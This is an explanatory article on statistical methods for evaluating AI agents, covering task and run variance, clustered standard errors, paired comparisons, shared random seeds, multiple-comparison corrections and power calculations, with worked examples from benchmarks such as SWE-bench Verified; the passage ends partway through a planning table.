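# Variance reduction and statistical evidence in evaluations of frontier AI agents

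## Why the same agent gets different scores

An AI agent is a language model that works through a program called a harness. The harness gives the model a task description, then runs each command the model writes and returns the result, until the model submits its work or time runs out. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with a starting environment and a scoring rule. A run is one scored attempt at one task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent receives a bug report from a real Python project, edits the code, and succeeds if the project's automated tests then pass. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

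A dangerous-capability evaluation has the same form, but its tasks test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network. Developers use the result to decide whether a model needs further safeguards, so an error matters more than it would in a leaderboard ranking.

An agent run twice on the same benchmark will usually get two different scores. Averaging thousands of runs would make the difference negligible, but agents' runs take a lot of time and computation. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs done at a computer's command line, allows eight hours for each task. One leaderboard entry used 6.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the model Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Sonnet 5. Most papers on agents therefore report a single run per task (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus,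 *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026).

### What a score estimates

Suppose an agent attempts each of 500 tasks once and solves 300, a score of 60%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities this score can represent: benchmark accuracy, the agent's success rate on exactly these 500 tasks, and generalized accuracy, its success rate on the wider population of similar tasks. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another draw of 500 tasks might have been easier or harder. As NIST notes in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most claims about what an agent can do are about the wider population, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024)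 treats every benchmark as a random sample from such a population.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would settle on with unlimited data. For pass-or-fail scores with success rate p on n independent tasks it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 55.7% to 64.3%. Intervals built this way contain the true value 95 times in 100, provided that chance is the only source of error.

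Bias is error that consistently shifts scores in one direction, and collecting more data does not remove it. If the scoring tests reject one in twenty correct solutions, an agent that solves 60% of tasks will score 57% on average, a bias of −3 points whether the evaluation has 500 tasks or 50,000.

A one-sided test checks whether the true rate is above a stated value, such as 55%. An agent whose true rate was exactly 55% would score 60% or more only about 1.2% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so an evaluator who observes a score of 60% concludes that the agent's true rate is above 55%. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the agent's true rate is 58%, this test has a power of 38%, so it would miss the three-point difference 62% of the time. A test's failure to find a difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing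 its power.

### Task variance and run variance

The luck in a score comes from two places, and the standard derivation, which Miller applies to language models, separates them in a few lines. Write the score on task i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the agent's success rate on that task over endless runs and εᵢ is the luck of the one run that took place. On every task εᵢ averages to zero, so it has no correlation with xᵢ, and the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

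Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²],

where σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ on task i and E denotes the average over tasks. Var(x) is the task variance. E[σᵢ²] is the run variance. Dividing their sum by n gives the variance of the benchmark score, and its square root is the standard error.

With pass-or-fail scoring, σᵢ² equals xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is 0.25 on a task that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 on one that it solves nine times in ten, and zero on one that it always or never solves. Two agents can both score 60% with the same total variance, 0.24, from different sources. Agent A solves the same 300 of 500 tasks every time and never solves the others, so all of its variance is task variance. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task, so all of its variance is run variance. After one run per task, both have a standard error of 2.2 points, and their scores look the same. On a second run of the benchmark,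 agent A would score exactly 60% again, while agent B's score would move by a few points. Repeated runs can therefore make the estimate more precise for agent B but not for agent A, which needs new tasks. Real agents fall between the two. In Miller's worked example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, task variance is 1/12 and run variance is 1/6, or two thirds of the total.

### Related tasks

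The formula for the standard error assumes that tasks are independent draws, but often they are not. A benchmark may hold several tasks from one software project, several questions about one passage, or one question in ten languages, and an agent that fails one task in such a cluster will tend to fail the others. For every pair of tasks in the same cluster, Miller's correction adds the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean, divided by n², to the naive squared standard error. If paired scores tend to deviate in the same direction, the sum of these terms is positive and the standard error grows.

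When clusters have equal size m and scores within a cluster have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, with 100 tasks in 20 clusters of five, ρ = 0.5 and a score of 60%, the naive standard error is 4.9 points. The correction triples the variance, so the corrected standard error is 8.5 points, and the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

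The effect can be just as large on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the naive formula. The clustered error was 1.88 times the naive one on a mathematics test translated into several languages, and 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. Safety tests have the same clustered structure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) puts each question in six paraphrases and counts the 180 results as 30 independent units.

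Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster, and published formulas can get this wrong. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as though each were a fresh task, although elsewhere the paper warns against pooling runs in this way. With 64 runs on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that call for tools, the formula would give a score of 50% a standard error of 0.5 points. If 60% of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the correct figure is 3.0 points.

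### How far identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, made the largest measurement of run variance in coding agents. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs and 25.6 billion tokens. The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and is more useful than the range because the range would widen with more passes.

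All of this is run variance, since the 500 tasks stayed the same. The model DeepSWE-Preview in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the formula above, run variance is about half of its total variance. For Devstral-2 in a simpler harness, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the share is about a quarter. Both shares are rough, because ten passes give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. DeepSWE-Preview's single-pass standard error rises from 1.5 points for these 500 tasks to 2.1 points for a claim about similar tasks in general.

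The effect of chance is clearer on individual tasks. In five runs at each task, DeepSWE-Preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. So for more than a third of the benchmark, whether the agent seemed able to do a task depended on the run.

Runs of the same agent on the same task diverge early. With DeepSWE-Preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs produced different text by the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model deterministic, delayed the divergence only to token 56, because rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still vary. Two temperature-zero runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote 93 identical tokens about a bug in the web framework Django before they diverged. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory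 and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of scores either, and it cut DeepSWE-Preview's average in the simpler harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, so evaluators who do this for stability are measuring a different agent. Miller had already advised against it on theoretical grounds. In one example from Miller's paper, it removes the run variance but triples the task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

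Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs nine passes through the benchmark to detect a true gain of 2 points between two agents, assuming 80% power and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36 passes each. With 500 tasks, nine passes by two agents require 9,000 runs, or nearly 4 billion tokens at the study's average length, and the result would still hold only for those tasks. The models in the study are well behind the frontier, where agents now solve more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified. At 80%, the standard deviation between passes cannot exceed 1.8 points, and it falls as agents solve more of the tasks on every pass. The paper suggests that longer tasks will amplify the noise, which is plausible, but its experiments did not vary task length.

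Several groups express the split between task variance and run variance as an intraclass correlation, which is task variance divided by the sum of the two. It is 1 when repeated runs always agree and 0 when tasks do not differ in difficulty for the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues, of the search company You.com, measured values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, and from 0.4955 to 0.7118 on a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents. The lowest value, 0.304, was for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it solved 6.6% of questions and 70% of the variance was random variation between runs of the same question. GPT-5 solved 44.2% on the same level, with a correlation of 0.629.

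A gain in accuracy can deserve trust even if the intraclass correlation does not rise, contrary to the paper's advice. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time is excellent, yet its correlation is zero because no task is harder for it than another. The correlation depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. It helps in deciding how to allocate runs, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

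In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variance in agents' scores comes from how users set them up. They gave agents four scientific jobs, each with a published specialist model that the agent had to decide how to use. They tested 432 configurations, varying the information supplied, the handling of the model's reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model, and ran each configuration five times on every job. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. With all completed runs included, configurations explained 39.4%. The 46.1% and 39.4% figures are intraclass correlations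 across configurations rather than tasks, so they are not comparable with the GAIA figures. If two configurations are compared using one run each, about half the variance in the difference between their scores comes from run-to-run variation.

In the most intensive replication, *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of harness and model 52 times on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Within a typical pairing, results on the accuracy measure had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons based on three runs per pairing, a common number, the weaker pairing scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

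### Machines and graders

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same harness under six limits on memory and processing power. Between the strictest limit and no limit, the score rose by 6 points, and crashes and other infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in score was within the noise, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could install large libraries and run tests that needed a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

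Whether infrastructure effects count as noise depends on the comparison. A server that slows down at busy hours adds random error, and Anthropic's engineers have seen pass rates vary with the time of day, though they have not measured the effect. A memory limit that applies to every run shifts all the scores in the same direction, so two laboratories with different limits can each repeat their runs a hundred times and still disagree. Tasks that never run also make scores harder to compare. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

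When no automatic test exists, another language model often does the grading, and its verdicts vary with the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates each source of variance separately. In a test of the safety of 141 chatbot replies with three AI judges, terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance of the average score, while the wording of the instructions on its own hardly mattered. Across the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

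Collecting more items under one judge makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around that judge's opinion. Messing checked how often a nominal 95% interval from one judge and one set of instructions contained the average over all judges and instructions, using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Coverage was reasonable at 100 comparisons but had fallen to 78% at 2,000.

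Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges differ, although the share stayed between 68 and 83% when Messing left out any one of them. Kaplan tested two small open models for changes in behaviour after further training and found the opposite, with most of the noise coming from the model under test. The study designs probably explain part of the disagreement. Kaplan uses the same judge before and after a model is changed, so any constant bias in the judge cancels out, whereas Messing asks how much the result would change with a different judge.

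Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows that the uncertainty in a score depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard's intervals are right for those 89 tasks in that harness, but few people interpret a leaderboard that narrowly.

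### Errors that more data do not remove

All the techniques in the following sections, including repeated runs, paired designs and importance sampling, reduce random error. They do not correct systematic error from sources such as flawed tasks, biased graders or a badly configured agent. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and adding runs or using them more efficiently reduces only the variance.

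The agent in the earlier example has a true success rate of 60%, and its scoring tests reject one correct solution in twenty. The 95% interval contains the true rate about 73% of the time with 500 tasks, but about 1% of the time with 5,000.

Flaws in an evaluation can change scores far more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks asked for results no one could reproduce exactly. With these faults corrected and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A standard error computed on the original runs could not have revealed this 53-point gap. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks, and several that no agent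 had ever solved turned out to be solvable.

A biased grader can reverse a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system truly succeeds 65% of the time, 2 points more than the old one. The AI judge recognises good answers from the new version 3 points less often, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The judge's general imprecision shrinks the measured gain to about 1.7 points, and the lost recognition subtracts another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, leaving a measured effect of −0.25 points. Adding tasks would only increase confidence in the wrong sign. Evaluators also cannot assume that a judge's error rates measured on one agent apply to the next, since, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues, those rates can depend on the kind of transcript being judged.

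Weak elicitation is the systematic error that matters most in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance by giving it a good harness, enough time, and the right tools and instructions. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, changing the information given to the agent moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the run-to-run standard deviation. This effect was larger than that of model size on every job where they compared the two. If an evaluator gives the model less help than a determined attacker would, the score will be too low, and repeating the test only narrows the interval around that low score. On a leaderboard, the model drops a few places. In a test of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level at which its developer has promised further safeguards, the same error can make a dangerous model look safe.

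## Repeating runs and comparing agents on the same tasks

The simplest way to reduce random error is to run the agent several times on each task and average the results. Suppose the agent makes K independent runs at each of n tasks, and its score on a task is the share of those runs that succeed. Averaging divides σᵢ², the variance due to luck on that task, by K. It does nothing to the task variance, because a hard task is equally hard on every run. The standard error of the benchmark score is therefore

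SE = √((Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K)/n).

In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, where Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σᵢ²] is 1/6, a benchmark of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5.0 points with one run per task. The standard error falls to 4.1 points with two runs, 3.5 with four and 3.2 with ten. More runs cannot reduce it below √((1/12)/100), or 2.9 points. These figures apply to a claim about similar tasks in general. A claim about these 100 tasks alone has no task variance, so its standard error is 4.1 points with one run, half that with four, and approaches zero as runs are added.

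Real agents can have less run variance than this. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs per task. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time and had mixed results on the other 35. Run variance made up 34% of the total variance. For one session of 512 runs, the formula √(p(1 − p)/512) gives a standard error of 1.75 points at the agent's success rate of 19.5%. The correct standard error is 1.0 point for claims about these 128 tasks and about 3.0 points for claims about similar tasks in general. Unlimited repeats would lower the 3.0 only to 2.8.

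Repeats add even less when the environment is tightly controlled. In *ContractBench* (2026), an agent benchmark that runs on a simulated clock, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result on all three runs. Most of the disagreement between runs came from eight tasks in which success depended on timing.

### More tasks or more runs

With a fixed budget of B = nK runs, the variance of the score is

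Var(x)/n + E[σᵢ²]/B.

The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the second stays the same however the evaluator divides the budget. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use every available task before repeating any. In Miller's example, 400 runs give a standard error of 9.4 points with 10 tasks run 40 times each, 3.5 points with 100 tasks run four times each, and 2.5 points with 400 tasks run once each.

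The argument assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. Often it costs much more, because someone has to write the task, build its environment and check its scoring. If preparing a task costs as much as c runs, the standard result for sampling in two stages puts the best number of runs per task at

K = √(c × E[σᵢ²]/Var(x)).

This gives four runs per task in Miller's example and two for the small coding agent above, if adding a new task takes as many resources as eight runs.

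Some repeats are also needed to find out how precise a score is, since an evaluator cannot tell a consistent agent from an erratic one using single runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, where the aim is to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs. If the five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but an evaluator with only single runs cannot know that they agree. Cheng and colleagues prove that a valid interval from single runs cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, even for a perfectly consistent agent.

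One method runs every task once and a random quarter of the tasks a second time, then uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to bound the error. When the runs always agree, the interval can shrink in proportion to 1/n. In a test on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16, and the median reduction was 30.6%. The guarantee covers the planned runs on these tasks, not new tasks.

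The evaluator has to choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results. Repeating only the tasks whose first two runs disagree, because the others seem settled, biases the score. Suppose the agent solves a task 20% of the time. It fails both runs 64% of the time, which leaves the task with a score of zero, and passes both 4% of the time, which leaves it with a score of one. In the remaining 32% of cases, further runs would bring the score to the true 20%. The average score is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.2, or 10.4%, about half the true rate.

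### Why a lower temperature does not help

Lowering the sampling temperature to remove run variance takes less compute than repeating runs, but it can bias the score. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, it cut one agent's score by a third and did not make the scores steadier. Miller's second example shows how the bias arises. A model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so it averages 66.7%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, which is right on the three quarters of questions where its chance was above one half. The score rises to 75% even though the model's underlying probabilities are unchanged. Run variance disappears, but task variance grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

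Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same trade-off between run variance and task variance in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. In comparisons between models, most of the noise was run variance at temperature 0.8 and task variance at 0.2, while the total barely changed. Repeated runs could therefore remove less of the noise at the lower temperature.

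For multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends eliminating run variance by using the probability the model assigns to the right answer as the score. This doesn't work for agents, because their success depends on thousands of tokens and on the environment's responses.

### Pairing by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of the luck in their scores is common to both. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both agents score low, and the gap between them changes less than either score does. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task, dᵢ = s_A,i − s_B,i. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The luck of A's runs is independent of the luck of B's, so only their success rates can vary together, and

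SE(paired) = √((Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B))/n).

An evaluator does not have to estimate the covariance separately. The standard deviation of the n differences, divided by √n, gives the same answer.

Suppose two agents each attempt 500 tasks once. Both solve 228 tasks, A alone solves 72, B alone solves 47, and neither solves the other 153, so A scores 60% and B 55%. Treating the scores as independent gives the 5-point gap a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from −1.1 to 11.1, which doesn't show which agent is better. A paired analysis instead uses the difference between the agents' results on each task. For single pass-or-fail runs, the variance of these differences is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree minus the square of the gap, here 119/500 − 0.05² = 0.2355. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval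 from 0.7 to 9.3, so A's lead is statistically significant.

McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such data, uses the same counts. Its statistic is (|72 − 47| − 1)²/119 = 4.84, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84.

Pairing does not reduce the standard error when the covariance between the two agents' scores is zero. This happens if a task's difficulty for one agent is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, or if all tasks are equally difficult for one of them. When the covariance is negative, as it may be for two specialists in opposite fields, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one but is still correct. Miller expects positive covariance even between unrelated models, since some questions are hard for almost any model.

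Pairing helps little when run variance dominates, even if the covariance is positive. The table gives the standard error, in points, of the difference between two agents on 100 tasks with evenly spread success rates. The correlation is between the two agents' success rates across tasks.

| | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
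| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

When each agent runs each task once, pairing lowers the standard error by no more than a sixth, even at a correlation of 0.9. Running each task many times increases that reduction to two thirds at the same correlation.

Readers can do a paired analysis of other people's results only if they have the results for each task, or at least the correlation r between the two agents' scores. If SE_A and SE_B are the two agents' standard errors, the squared paired standard error is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B. If tasks come in clusters, Miller applies the clustered correction to the differences between the agents' scores on each task instead of to the scores themselves.

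Pairing by task does not cancel differences between machines or times of day. To account for these, *Contain, Conform, Compare* reruns the baseline agent in the same job queue as every batch of candidates. The baseline succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference well within its run-to-run variance.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports a fully paired experiment. Coding agents in every condition attempted the same 136 tasks with the same four random seeds, for 544 runs per condition. To get an interval for the difference between two conditions, the paper drew 136 tasks at random with replacement, kept all the runs of each drawn task together as a cluster, and recalculated the difference. It repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

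### How much noise pairing leaves

Wang measured run variance and task variance for pairs of models with similar scores, across many benchmarks and with up to 1,000 answers per question. At ordinary sampling temperatures, run variance usually exceeded the task variance left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to tasks was typically less than half the standard error due to runs. According to Wang, models trained on similar data by similar methods tend to do poorly on the same questions, so pairing cancels most of the task variance.

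Pairing and repetition therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by about 12 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang's example on SWE-bench Verified compares two versions of a coding agent during training that started from the same saved model. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive saved models raised the z-score to 3.5. If all the noise left after pairing were run variance, averaging five results would have multiplied the z-score by √5, to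 3.8. The observed 3.5 is close to that, so run variance accounts for nearly all of the remaining noise. The five saved models differ slightly, though, so the result describes a stretch of training rather than a single agent.

These findings are consistent with the advice to prefer new tasks over repeats. At equal cost, new tasks are still at least as good, because they reduce both kinds of variance. But in a paired comparison of similar agents, little task variance remains, so repeats are almost as valuable. An evaluator who has already run all 500 tasks of a benchmark can still learn a lot by running them again.

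Wang also offers a rule of thumb for people who have only the published scores. For agents of similar ability and one run per task, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. Two agents that score around 60% on 500 tasks must be about 4.3 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, where an unpaired test would require 6.1. The rule fits the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard well, apart from two outliers that used a deterministic filter. It fails on multiple-choice tests when the models do little better than guess, because lucky guesses are independent and pairing cannot cancel the noise they add.

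With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so evaluators have to decide separately how large a difference matters. The average score may also be the wrong thing to compare. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B's average is five times higher, but a user who can check answers and keep trying will eventually solve every question with A and only half with B.

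Pairing cancels only the difficulty that both agents share. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes what remains as interactions, meaning advantages one agent has on a particular task, harness or benchmark. Adding tasks averages out the task interactions but not an agent's advantage in the one harness the evaluator used, so a very precise comparison in that harness can still reverse in another.

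### Sharing the luck of the environment

Random events in the environment also affect an agent's score. A tool may time out, a simulated customer may make an unusual request, or a game may begin from a bad position. An evaluator who controls the random number generator can expose both agents to the same events, which increases the covariance between their scores. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers.

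Pairing runs by random seed can make comparisons much more precise in simulations. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares versions of a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. The economy has 100 households, and a learning algorithm sets taxes. Each of 22 seeds fixed the starting conditions, the events and the randomness in training for both versions. Across seeds, the two versions' outcomes were correlated at between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that treated the 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018. An unpaired experiment would have needed about 21 times as many runs to produce an interval as narrow as the paired one.

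If the two versions' outcomes have equal variance and correlation ρ, then r paired runs estimate the difference between the versions as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is negative. Sharma's correlations were high because the two versions were nearly identical and the same seed tended to lead both to the same kind of tax policy.

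Two language-model agents soon take different actions, and from then on a shared seed may no longer produce the same chance events for both. A standard random number generator produces a fixed sequence from a given seed, and each event in the simulation takes the next number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. Without a vaccine, the first number infects person 1, the second sets that person's incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 falls ill. If person 1 is vaccinated and stays healthy, the simulation skips the incubation time and uses the second number for person 2, so the vaccination can change whether an unrelated person falls ill. Even a placebo can do this if the program draws a number to check whether it worked.

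Similarly, if an agent makes one additional tool call, every later random number shifts. Even two runs of the same agent usually diverge within a few tokens, so two different agents are unlikely to stay synchronized. Buffalo and colleagues warn that the variance reduction then becomes unpredictable, and that variance can even increase.

Their remedy is to attach each random number to a named event instead of a position in the sequence. The program computes the number from the seed and a label such as "second attempt to refund order 17", so every agent that attempts this refund a second time gets the same result, whatever it did before. The evaluator has to decide which events count as the same. If the label included the wording of the request, for example, two agents that phrased it differently would get different random numbers.

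Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, applied the method to a small language model working in a simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible tool calls failed or returned faulty data. Each fault was labelled with the tool, the record concerned and the attempt number. The measured luck share λ, the fraction of the variance in results that comes from which faults occur, was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after. Giving two runs of the same agent the same faults removes this fraction, so the variance of the difference between the runs is multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, this reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of runs. A comparison of two different agents would gain less if they handled the faults differently. Sakib also chose the fault rate so that luck would noticeably affect the results.

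Sharing faults across a single agent's runs makes the estimate of its average less precise. G runs that all face the same faults give only as much precision as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ) independent runs, so eight runs at λ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8. The evaluator should therefore draw new faults for each repeat and give all agents the same faults within that repeat.

Sakib also gives an example in which shared randomness increases variance. A grader wrongly fails 10% of successful runs, and a training algorithm compares eight runs to decide how to change the model. Sharing the grader's errors across the eight runs reduces the variance of the difference between any two of them by 9%, but makes the variance of the resulting change to the model 2.2 times as large. This is because one shared error cancels the whole group's contribution, whereas separate errors would affect only some of its runs.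 The problem arises in training, not in a simple comparison of two scores, where positive covariance always reduces the variance of the difference.

### Comparing many agents

Comparing every pair of four agents takes six tests, and each test at the 5% level can produce a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models in which at least one of the six tests was significant 19% of the time. The rate would be 26% if the tests were independent, but it is lower here because the comparisons share models, so their false positives tend to occur together.

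The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and in the simulation it brought the false-alarm rate down to 4.2%. Holm's correction also keeps this rate at or below 5%, and it detects at least as many real differences. For m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Evaluators who can tolerate a few false findings among many can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of significant findings that are false.

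Correcting for multiple comparisons changes the conclusions on real benchmarks. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Pairing reduced the standard errors by about a fifth but did not change the number of significant pairs. In *evalci*, a free software library for these tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on the older MMLU test. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, though each would have been without the correction. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and could not pair results by question. A paired analysis might find fewer uncertain gaps.

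The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the final report. A developer who tests ten variants of an agent and publishes the best has made many comparisons, and the best variant's score is also biased upwards. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation in each score, the best of ten equally good variants will appear, on average, 2.3 points better than it is. Running that variant again and reporting only the new result removes this bias.

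Combining results from several benchmarks can also strengthen the evidence. Wang suggests adding the z-scores from each benchmark and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If agent A beats agent B with z-scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.6 on three independent benchmarks, none of the results is significant alone, but the combined z-score is 4.3/√3, or about 2.5, which is significant.

### Planning a comparison

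A power calculation gives the number of tasks that a comparison requires before anyone pays for the full experiment. Miller's formula for a paired design is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the task variance left after pairing, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two agents' run variances. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%, and the squared sum is about 7.85. The steps are:

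1. Run both agents on a pilot sample of tasks, with the same number of runs K, at least two, on each task.
2. For each agent and task, find the share p of runs that succeeded and calculate p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). The averages over tasks are σ_A² and σ_B².
3. On each task, subtract B's share from A's. Take the variance of these differences over all tasks, and subtract σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K. The remainder is ω².
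4. Choose δ and the number of runs per task for the full experiment, and calculate n.

The subtraction in step 3 is necessary because the difference between two averages of a few runs is partly luck, which would otherwise count as task variance. When Wang left it out in a test on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimates were off by about 70%, and adding more questions did not help.

Suppose the pilot gives ω² = 0.02 and run variances of 0.10 for each agent, plausible figures for two similar agents. The results are:

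| Runs per task | Tasks required to detect 3 points | Runs per agent | Smallest difference detectable with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,919 | 1,919 | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 1,047 | 2,094 | 4.3 points |
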